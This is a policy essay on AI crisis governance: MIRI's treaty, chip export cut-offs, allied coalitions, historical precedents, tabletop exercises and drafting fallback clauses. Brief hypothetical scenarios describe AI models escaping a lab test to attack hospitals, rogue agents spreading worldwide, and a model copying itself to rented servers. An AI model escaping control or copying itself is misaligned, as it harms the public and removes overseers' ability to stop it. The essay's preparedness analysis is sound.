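| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China, then the chip-making states | Halt large training runs, gather chips at monitored sites, restrain outsiders |
| Pause between states | The United States and China | Stop training and accept checks |
| British shutdown order | The United States | Help to make an American developer comply |
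| American licence or shutdown order | Only those with copies of the model on their territory | Find the copies and stop them |

The chip cut-off can work without every supplier country, because closing one stage of production is enough if all the suppliers at that stage join in. The Dutch government could close the EUV stage alone, through ASML, while closing the memory stage would take both South Korea and the United States. Suppose the Dutch and the South Koreans each have a 0.7 chance of joining an American cut-off and decide independently. Either one joining would be enough to close a stage, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. A treaty that needed both would have a 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, chance of getting them.

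But cutting off supply would stop production sooner at some stages than at others. A factory that already has its EUV machines can run them for a while without new ones, whereas a chipmaker cut off from memory has to stop once its stock runs out. The two governments also may not decide independently. If the same quarrel with Washington would make both refuse, the chance that at least one joins falls from 0.91 towards 0.7.

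### Can a coalition restrain the states outside it?

MIRI doesn't expect every country to sign its treaty at the start. Critics object that the holdouts would race ahead while the cautious countries stood still. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition could hold them back, in roughly these steps:

1. Members control the factories, machines and memory that advanced chips need, and they stop exports to outsiders. They also monitor their own data centres, so outsiders can't rent chips there.
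2. The chips that outsiders already own wear out or become obsolete.
3. Joining brings access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and staying out brings trade restrictions.
4. Members forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere in the world.
5. Members share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and can demand an inspection within 24 hours.
6. If a project is still heading for superintelligence, members escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

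The team concedes that this can't remove the danger completely, since one careless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's restraint.

The first step looks good if both leading powers join, because together they have bought more than four-fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022. But even a small share held elsewhere could still matter. One per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold in that time is 200,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's ceiling, in about two weeks. The team therefore calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

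If China stays out, the first step mostly fails. The team's claim that no outsider could build state-of-the-art hardware assumes China is a member. Otherwise, the coalition faces a nuclear power with its own chip industry, which export controls can only slow down.

Better algorithms work against the second step. If outsiders lose 15% of their chips a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third, the effective power of their remaining chips still grows about 2.5 times a year (0.85 × 3). It shrinks only if research bans hold the yearly gain in efficiency below about 18% (0.85 × 1.18 is roughly 1). The team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if nearly all the leading researchers live in member states and obey the ban. But in the first year, outsiders could still use everything published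 before the ban.

Some evidence suggests that the rewards in step three would appeal to smaller states. The United Nations collected over 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An offer of computing power might therefore persuade governments even if a warning about extinction would not.

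Chinese researchers also have doubts about restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) objects that AI research is too dispersed for a pause to control, which is much the same objection Koonin raised to licensing. Its point about American secrecy is stronger. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks, where a Chinese inspector would be unlikely to see it.

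### Sanctions, sabotage and force

For the last step, the MIRI team offers North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea is a discouraging one, because it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building them through two decades of sanctions. The world has lived with the failure to stop it, but the team believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so its coalition can't let even one country defy it in the same way. Sabotage and air strikes have set back Iran's programme several times, which is closer to what the treaty needs.

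Force can also make the target more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor turned a drifting nuclear programme into a secret and much more serious effort to build a bomb.

Members would also have to agree that a project was dangerous enough to attack. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and France and Germany opposed the war. AI projects might be easier to misjudge, because the same chips can run a model for customers or train a new one. After a destructive attack, governments would probably be more willing to use force, but also more likely to act on poor evidence.

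Much depends on the target. Sanctions against a small country with one large data centre would cost little, and a coalition could conceivably seize the hardware. It is hard to imagine any coalition doing that in the United States or China, which have the most chips and also have nuclear missiles.

A founding member that left would be just as hard to restrain. The treaty gives a departing state 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, but a state that leaves to race has no reason to help. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with one day's notice. It argued that it had already served the rest of the required three months' notice in 1993, when it announced its withdrawal and then suspended it.

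### Allies and chip-making machines

The United States has been trying to hold together a coalition for a chip cut-off since 2022, in fairly calm conditions. That October, it restricted exports of chip-making machines to China without waiting for its allies. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said the Netherlands would make its own assessment and not copy the American rules exactly. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, 11 months after the American ones.

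Chinese chipmakers stocked up on the machines they could still buy, and China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. The US government then pressed its allies to stop servicing machines that were already in Chinese factories. Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister at the time, replied that his government would also consider ASML's economic interests.

Allies did eventually join, so their record of cooperation is better than it looks from any single dispute, but an emergency proposal might need them to act within 11 days.

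Washington can try to skip the negotiation by claiming authority over foreign products that rely on American technology. It widened that claim in December 2024 but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. In 1982, by contrast, President Reagan barred European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, after the Polish government imposed martial law. The Polish crisis had alarmed the Europeans too, but they still wanted the gas. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions five months after extending them to Europe.

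Allies also have to consider how China might retaliate. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, ordinary chips for cars. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch suspended the takeover order after seven weeks. A government that joined an emergency cut-off of AI chips would have to expect similar retaliation, when its economy might already be in trouble.

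### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. The other signers were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the signers proposed five working groups but left open how to carry out their commitments and who would pay.

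Of the four partners that a chip cut-off needs, only Japan and South Korea signed that day. Tanner and colleagues report that the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June and that Taiwan had endorsed its principles in a separate statement. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week, and that some EU members worried about the breadth of Washington's rules and about Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

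The declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. It would help in an emergency by giving officials people to call, but each government would still have to decide whether to stop its own companies. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, says the partners have agreed to treat the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility. The agreement doesn't specify what the partners must do for one another if China retaliates.

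The San Francisco Declaration doesn't name China, but China saw itself as the target. A foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles". An official newspaper wrote, "This is not a safeguard of security, but a shackle on development." Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) also predicts that the signers' own companies will lose markets if China is excluded. China has been gathering partners too. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai.

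The two coalitions that the drafts need are awkward to combine, because the chip cut-off targets China, which MIRI's treaty needs as a founder. Each new step towards the cut-off gives China another reason to suspect that a treaty limiting chips is another form of the same policy.

Public opinion in partner countries could also be a problem. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports large protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

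### Paris, Beijing and the United Nations

Six days before the San Francisco signing, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signers. The official list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

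The declaration's most useful promise for emergencies comes from the developers, who undertake to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly cover training or internal use. The governments' promises are weaker, recognising only the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government hit by an AI incident could therefore cite the declaration when asking another for help, but could not demand it.

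Of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco, only Japan and Britain had also signed in Paris. The states that have agreed to protect chips are therefore mostly different from those that have agreed to warn each other about dangerous models.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave matching accounts, except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Each official text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has only one sentence on the channel, and neither sentence defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

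Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Voice of America reported that Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement.

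On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue it. The UN is the only one of these forums that includes every country, and all 193 member states could attend the Geneva dialogue. But the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the United States sent a working-level delegation to the first. The UN would be a reasonable place to adopt a treaty that the two leading powers had already agreed on.

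### Masks in 2020, missiles in 1962

A crisis would change these relationships quickly. Early in the pandemic, some EU countries held back medical supplies from their partners. Italy asked the other members for masks and other protective equipment at the end of February 2020. In the first week of March, France requisitioned its masks and Germany banned exports of protective equipment. Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, wrote that "not a single EU country responded to the Commission's call". By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly of medical goods.

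These were some of the closest allies in the world, with a common market and shared institutions. They hoarded masks because masks were scarce and exporting them left fewer at home. In mid-March the European Commission introduced controls on exports from the EU, and Germany soon dropped its ban on sales to its neighbours. The worst of the hoarding inside the EU was brief, but an emergency proposal depends on states cooperating in the first weeks.

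The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate more. They had come close to nuclear war, and slow communications had made the crisis worse. American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

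The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and had mostly been stuck on inspections. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided that dispute by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to verify from a distance. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year. The Cuban missile crisis made two enemies willing to accept a modest agreement that they could check for themselves, but it didn't create a coalition able to restrain other countries.

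Much of the difference seems to come from what states had to share. Sending masks abroad left a country with less protection, while a test ban gave both sides something they wanted and required each to give up only what the other gave up. An AI crisis would probably involve both kinds of choice. Chips, and models that can find and repair software flaws, would be scarce like masks, so governments would want to keep them. A halt to training is more like a test ban. The same government might therefore agree to a pause but refuse to export chips.

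Blame would also affect whether states cooperate. Neither superpower could plausibly treat the Cuban missile crisis as entirely the other's problem, because it had nearly destroyed both. But if one state's AI model damaged another's power grid, the victim would want evidence, compensation or revenge, and the state responsible would have good legal and military reasons to keep its records secret.

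### An accident in an ally's laboratory

Suppose a French developer's model escapes during a test and breaks into American hospitals. An American shutdown order would have no force in France. The United States would need the developer's logs to find out where the model went, but France would have an interest in protecting a valuable company from lawsuits. France has signed the Paris Call's language on sharing information about incidents, but the United States hasn't, so the two would have to rely on older arrangements between their security services.

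If the developer rented American chips, Washington could apply pressure quickly, because the cloud company could cut off the developer's access. Cutting it off might also destroy the records the investigators wanted, or stop the French engineers trying to contain the model.

A scandal from 1987 gives some grounds for hope that states would still cooperate. That year the public learned that a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress imposed sanctions, but Japan tightened its export laws and its alliance with the United States survived. The anger strengthened the common rules because both governments already accepted them and the sales had plainly broken them, but no comparable rules exist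 yet for AI incidents.

For most countries, though, the ally's laboratory is likely to be American. Japan or Canada, for example, would then depend on the United States to stop the model and explain what had happened. When American officials became worried about two Anthropic models in June 2026, they first barred all foreigners from using them. The ban did not protect people abroad from a model that misbehaved on its own, and it gave allied governments no role in deciding when the danger was over.

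### The United States and China at war over Taiwan

A war between the United States and China would almost certainly end MIRI's treaty as written, because they are its two founders. Even a serious quarrel could stop communication over the incident channel. China has sometimes cut off communication to show displeasure, at times when an emergency proposal would need it most. It cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

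Rivalry by itself doesn't rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while American troops in Vietnam were fighting an enemy that the Soviet Union armed. But Soviet and American forces were not openly fighting each other, whereas Chinese and American forces might be if there were a war over Taiwan.

A crisis might make the chip cut-off easier to agree on. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than thirty governments, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, joined American controls on chips and other technology within weeks. That was much faster than in another case, where Dutch controls took 11 months to follow Washington's. The obstacle was leakage rather than the political decision, since Russia kept getting Western chips through places such as Hong Kong and Turkey.

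China would be much harder to isolate than Russia. It is South Korea's largest trading partner, and Samsung and SK Hynix both make much of their ordinary memory in Chinese factories, which Beijing could seize. Seoul would also have to think about North Korea while American forces were busy. The Dutch are farther away and have less to fear from Chinese missiles, though the Nexperia dispute showed how quickly China can hurt them. I still expect most of these governments would side with Washington if China had clearly attacked first. A blockade that China described as a customs inspection would make it easier for them to hesitate.

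### An ally that has lost its American models

Suppose that after a destructive attack, the US restricts its best AI models to Americans, and in the same week asks the Netherlands to stop servicing chip factories in China. Dutch hospitals and water companies would have just lost the models they were using to repair their systems, so the Dutch government could reasonably ask for that access back before doing anything else.

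Something like this happened with masks in April 2020, when the Trump administration asked the American manufacturer 3M to stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned of serious humanitarian consequences and of retaliation by other countries. Canada had some leverage, because a mill in British Columbia supplied pulp for American medical masks and gowns, and Canadian nurses crossed the border every day to work in Detroit. Within four days, 3M and the White House had a deal that let the exports continue.

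Dependence could also make an ally more obedient. A government that needs American models back may agree to a cut-off it would otherwise have resisted for months. This could work in a short emergency, and the June order lasted only 18 days. But it encourages the ally to make sure it can't be pressured this way again. Cameron Kerry, who worked on the Brookings account of the summer's summits, warned in the title of a July article that the order "scorches" Washington's hopes of exporting American AI. On December 2, the French presidency announced a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research, alongside the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Europeans have several reasons for wanting their own models, and a sudden American cut-off would strengthen all of them.

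Britain reacted this way when it lost access to American nuclear secrets. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, but the McMahon Act of 1946 ended American sharing of nuclear information with other countries. A few months later the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress relaxed the law for Britain only in 1958. An ally that lost American AI models could turn to a Chinese open-weight model within days, and over several years it could train its own. In that case, an emergency cut-off meant to keep the number of powerful models small would have added a developer.

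## How can a draft be written to survive the crisis it is for?

A drafter can't keep Taiwan's chip factories running or stop an ally from leaving a coalition, but can specify what to do if either happens. Most existing drafts cover neither case. A fairly inexpensive way to find such gaps is to take officials through a simulated crisis and note what they need that the draft doesn't provide.

### Plans that failed in exercises

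RAND has run many exercises of this kind. Usually, ten to sixteen people play the president's senior advisers for two hours, and the crisis gets worse halfway through. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025, with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators find that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

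The targeted shutdown plan failed most clearly. In all four runs, players wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and they had no arrangement with the companies that made them. Diplomacy was just as hard, because players wanted to deter China around Taiwan if it was responsible but wanted its help if AI agents were, and they thought they couldn't pursue both policies at once.

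*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at each. In the scenario, criminals were using a model whose developer the government had funded, so the officials' main option at first was to put pressure on the developer. Halfway through, an open-weight rival appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and that pressure was no longer much use. The officials also lost time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold for one, and they found international negotiations too slow.

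Other exercises exposed disagreements about what to do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 players, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it. Players who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

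Safeguards can weaken under attack too. In May 2026 the US Army held an exercise about a cyberwar set in 2027, with executives from 14 technology companies. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite" about how closely humans need to be involved (Breaking Defense, 2026).

These exercises prove very little about any particular draft. Two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts. Nobody gave the players a finished plan to carry out, so the runs show what they missed, not whether a plan would have worked. The organisers also told them to assume that technology and world politics had hardly changed except where the scenario specified otherwise, so the runs didn't test changes in much of what an emergency proposal depends on. A flaw can also easily go unnoticed in a few runs. If it had a one-in-five chance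 of appearing in each run, there would be a 41% chance (0.8^4) that it appeared in none of four runs.

The choice of scenario matters even more. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of disaster capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list. The AI exercises tend to be about cyberattacks, and none of those above centres on a crash in AI investment or a halt in chip production. Smith and colleagues plan to give later players ready-made plans to criticise. Giving them the text of a bill and removing a supplier or an agency halfway through the exercise would be a harder test.

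### Assumptions that someone checks, triggers that people can see

A draft can include an annex that lists the assumptions it depends on and gives, for each one, the name of the person who checks it, how often they check, and what happens if it proves false. For a chip register, one assumption might be that officials know where 90% of the country's AI chips are. A named official at the Commerce Department would compare the register with sales records and power use twice a year, and inspections would start if the figure fell below 90%. Naming a person is better than naming a department, where everyone can assume that somebody else is checking. British officials noted two years running that their flu strategy needed updating, but nobody updated it. The official also needs a deputy in another city. A public list of weak points would be useful to an enemy, so some entries may have to be secret.

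Triggers should depend on facts that officials can observe on the first day. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a law that applied only to attacks by AI would have been useless for the first week, because nobody knew what had caused the damage. A trigger tied to the effects, such as a payment network being down for 24 hours, avoids that wait.

A single number can fail, though, as the 7% oil trigger did. Suppose a draft uses three signals: a payment failure, simultaneous outages at several utilities, and a developer's report that it has lost control of a model. Each has an 80% chance of appearing in a real crisis and a 5% chance of appearing by mistake in any year. If they are independent, the draft can set the trigger in several ways:

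| Signals needed | Chance of catching a real crisis | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 14% |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

A drafter can use two of these rows. One signal could trigger a mild order, such as one to preserve records and answer officials' calls, and two could allow a shutdown order. The signals won't be fully independent, since an attack on networks could stop all three reports from arriving, so the draft could count a missing report as a signal. It should also prevent anyone who gains power from the trigger from controlling it. If the president may act alone whenever the regulator is "unavailable", a president could cause that by not appointing anyone to it.

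### Fallbacks, moving limits and end dates

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the thing it replaces, as happened with Libor, an interest rate based on what banks reported they would pay to borrow from each other. Trillions of dollars of contracts used Libor, and many provided that if it wasn't available, someone should ask several banks for quotes. But Libor was ending because banks no longer lent to each other in that way and didn't want to give quotes. In 2022 Congress had to pass a law to rescue contracts that had no workable fallback.

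A draft AI policy can make the same mistake by naming a backup agency in the same building, or a backup supplier that uses the same Taiwanese factory. A better fallback differs from the original in location, owner and method. If the agency that approves training runs can't be reached, for example, an official in another department could decide from paper records. The draft also needs a default for when nobody answers, and every default has a drawback. In MIRI's proposed treaty, a factory has to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track the chips. That is safe, but it means a cyberattack on the tracking system could cause a chip shortage.

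Writing a fallback into a treaty can also make the treaty harder to leave. International law lets a state withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances only in narrow cases, and only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely example of such a change is an outside state getting a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members. A clause that provides for this is good evidence the members foresaw it.

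Limits can adjust by formula, so that officials needn't negotiate a new number every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r a year, a cap that starts at 10^24 operations becomes

cap after t years = 10^24 ÷ r^t

A technical body would publish r every year, and the draft would set r at 3 if the body published nothing. After two years without a figure, the cap would be 1.1 × 10^23. This would be 2.25 times stricter than necessary if the true r was 2, and 4 times too lenient if it was 6. That is still better than leaving the cap alone, which would be 4 times too lenient if r was 2 and 36 times too lenient if it was 6. The Montreal Protocol has a related provision that lets its members tighten the schedule for a chemical already on its list, and the change binds all of them without a new round of ratification.

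An expiry date guards against a measure staying in force after its assumptions have stopped being true. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions that would end it entirely. He recommends a fixed term, with a new organisation set up at the start to work out when developers could safely resume. He admits that companies might use the term to prepare for a sprint once it ends, and that everyone with an interest would lobby as the date approached. In an emergency, the date might also arrive when the legislature can't meet, so a draft could allow one automatic extension of 30 days and require a vote for anything longer.

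Finke would let a state withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. The notice should give members time to stay ahead of an outsider who has started building. A crisis could change this number too, so the draft could tie the notice period to the fastest recent construction time.

Some parts of a response have to be in place before the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented servers. Someone has to detect it, one agency has to be in charge, and that agency needs legal power over the company that rents out the servers. A government could sign standby contracts now with cloud companies and with outside experts who could analyse a captured model. The annual fee would be small compared with the cost of negotiating during a blackout. But a bankrupt American company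 can usually ask a court to let it drop a contract, so after a crash in AI investment a legal duty would be safer.

Chatham House's three requirements for a ready-made agreement help to decide where each provision belongs. The fixed core should hold the main duties, definitions and defaults, because people need those when nobody can meet. Fallbacks for particular crises can go in modules, with an amendment procedure to update them.

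The third requirement, enforcement through existing bodies, saves time but assumes that those bodies will still function during the crisis, so each important task needs a backup body. Chatham House would also let governments leave burden-sharing and other hard questions until they approve the agreement. This makes drafting easier, but governments would be approving the agreement during the crisis, when it would be hardest to agree on how to share the burden.

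### One clause, rewritten

Here is a generic clause of the kind that many coalition proposals contain:

> No member shall permit the sale of new AI chips to a non-member.

Real versions are more detailed. Scher and colleagues include used chips and chip-making equipment, and create a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse a sale unless there is a good reason to allow it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that an international agency hadn't found compliant.

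Now suppose that a war stops production in Taiwan, and South Korea leaves the coalition under Chinese pressure. There are hardly any new chips to withhold. If 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 change hands each year (an invented rate), a million are on the used market, and the generic clause doesn't cover them. South Korean companies, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, can sell it to anyone. This version copes better:

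> 1. No member shall permit the sale, rental or transfer of AI chips or the memory for them, new or used, to a non-member, or let a non-member use more than 16 H100-equivalents remotely.
> 2. If world output of AI chips in any quarter falls below half the average of the previous four, each member shall register every transfer of AI chips within its territory.
> 3. If a state that supplies chips, memory or chip-making machines leaves, paragraph 1 still binds the remaining members. They shall stop supplying that state with machines and parts for making chips or memory, unless it agrees in writing to apply paragraph 1.
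> 4. The technical body decides whether paragraph 2 or 3 applies. If it has not decided within seven days, any three members may decide together.
> 5. A member may allow a transfer that an essential service urgently needs, if it publishes the reason within seven days.
> 6. Measures under paragraphs 2 and 3 end after 180 days unless the members vote to renew them.

| Added words | What they do | What they cost |
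|---|---|---|
| "rental or transfer", "new or used", remote use | Cover existing chips when there are no new ones | Dealers and cloud companies have to check every customer |
| "or the memory for them" | Cover a part that outsiders need to make their own chips | Memory makers lose customers |
| Register when output halves | Shows who is collecting scarce chips | Paperwork in the middle of a crisis |
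| "still binds the remaining members" | Stops one departure from excusing the rest | Members lose sales that the departed state may pick up |
| Stop machines and parts | Gives the departing state a reason to keep the controls | Members may lose memory they need, or face retaliation |
| "unless it agrees in writing" | Lets a state leave the coalition but keep the controls | Makes leaving cheaper |
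| "any three members may decide" | Works if the technical body can't meet | Three members could act in their own interest |
| Essential services | Keeps hospitals and power companies supplied | Smugglers will pose as hospitals |
| "end after 180 days" | Keeps emergency measures from becoming permanent | They could lapse during the war |

The exemption for states that agree in writing has a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their own treaty.

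No wording can make South Korea stop selling memory. Losing machines would hurt its factories only slowly, and if it retaliated by cutting off members' memory supply, they would have to rely mainly on the American company Micron. Members might therefore decide not to enforce paragraph 3. The rest of the clause would still protect the stock of existing chips.

Paragraph 4 addresses a problem that MIRI's treaty also has. Under that treaty, members may transfer chip-making equipment to each other only if the executive council agrees by consensus, and at first the council consists of the United States and China. If those two were at war, Japan couldn't lawfully import equipment for a factory to replace those in Taiwan.

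### Would lawmakers keep the fallbacks?

One objection is that careful drafting is wasted because drafts are templates that nobody will adopt unaltered. Others are already preparing to make those changes. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They want to shape the laws that American leaders will turn to, and much of their planning consists of educating members of Congress.

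Legislators often copy model legislation. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 bills in American states over eight years that were almost entirely copied from it, and over 2,100 of them became law. A drafter can allow for editing by making each fallback a separate paragraph that still works if someone pastes it into a different bill. Fallbacks may survive negotiation fairly well, because few lobbyists will spend effort on a paragraph that applies only if, for example, Taiwan stops making chips. A tired committee could also cut them first, and nobody has tested which is more likely.

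Complexity is a more serious worry. The rewritten clause is about thirteen times as long as the original, and someone could object to any paragraph. The 2008 bank rescue is encouraging, though, because a long bill still passed quickly. On September 20, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill that would have let the department spend $700 billion without court review. Members of both parties objected. The law that passed 13 days later ran to hundreds of pages, many of them about unrelated tax breaks, and included judicial review and two new oversight bodies. The three-page bill didn't save time, because it left out what legislators needed before they would vote for it.

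Congress could manage that because the building was open and the markets were falling every day. A drafter who expects worse conditions should provide only for the few failures that the likely crises would cause, and put the rest in modules for later. Officials must also be able to use the text at night. During the Fukushima accident, officials went to brief the prime minister without a copy of the emergency law, so a one-page summary of who signs what might be more useful than another fallback.

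### Who checks the emergency powers?

The most troubling objection is that fallback powers invite abuse. A rule that lets a second official act when the first is missing also lets people bypass the first. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They reply that without a treaty, superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it is much less persuasive to someone who worries about a government using today's AI and a real emergency to silence its critics.

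Chatham House wants emergency powers over AI to come with scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency. How well such safeguards work depends on their details. For example, an expiry date is weak if the person who holds the power can also renew it. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president renewed it every year. A draft can instead require a legislative vote to renew the powers.

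Courts have a mixed record in emergencies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In 1944 the same court had upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Even a ruling within 55 days would come too late for many AI orders. The licensing order against Anthropic, for example, lasted only 18 days.

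A draft could name a panel of judges in advance and give them 72 hours to hear a challenge to an emergency order, which would stay in force until they rule. If the courts can't sit, the order could lapse after two weeks unless leaders of both parties in the legislature confirm it. The government would have to publish every use of a fallback power within seven days. It could withhold evidence that an attacker might learn from, but not the fact that it had given the order.
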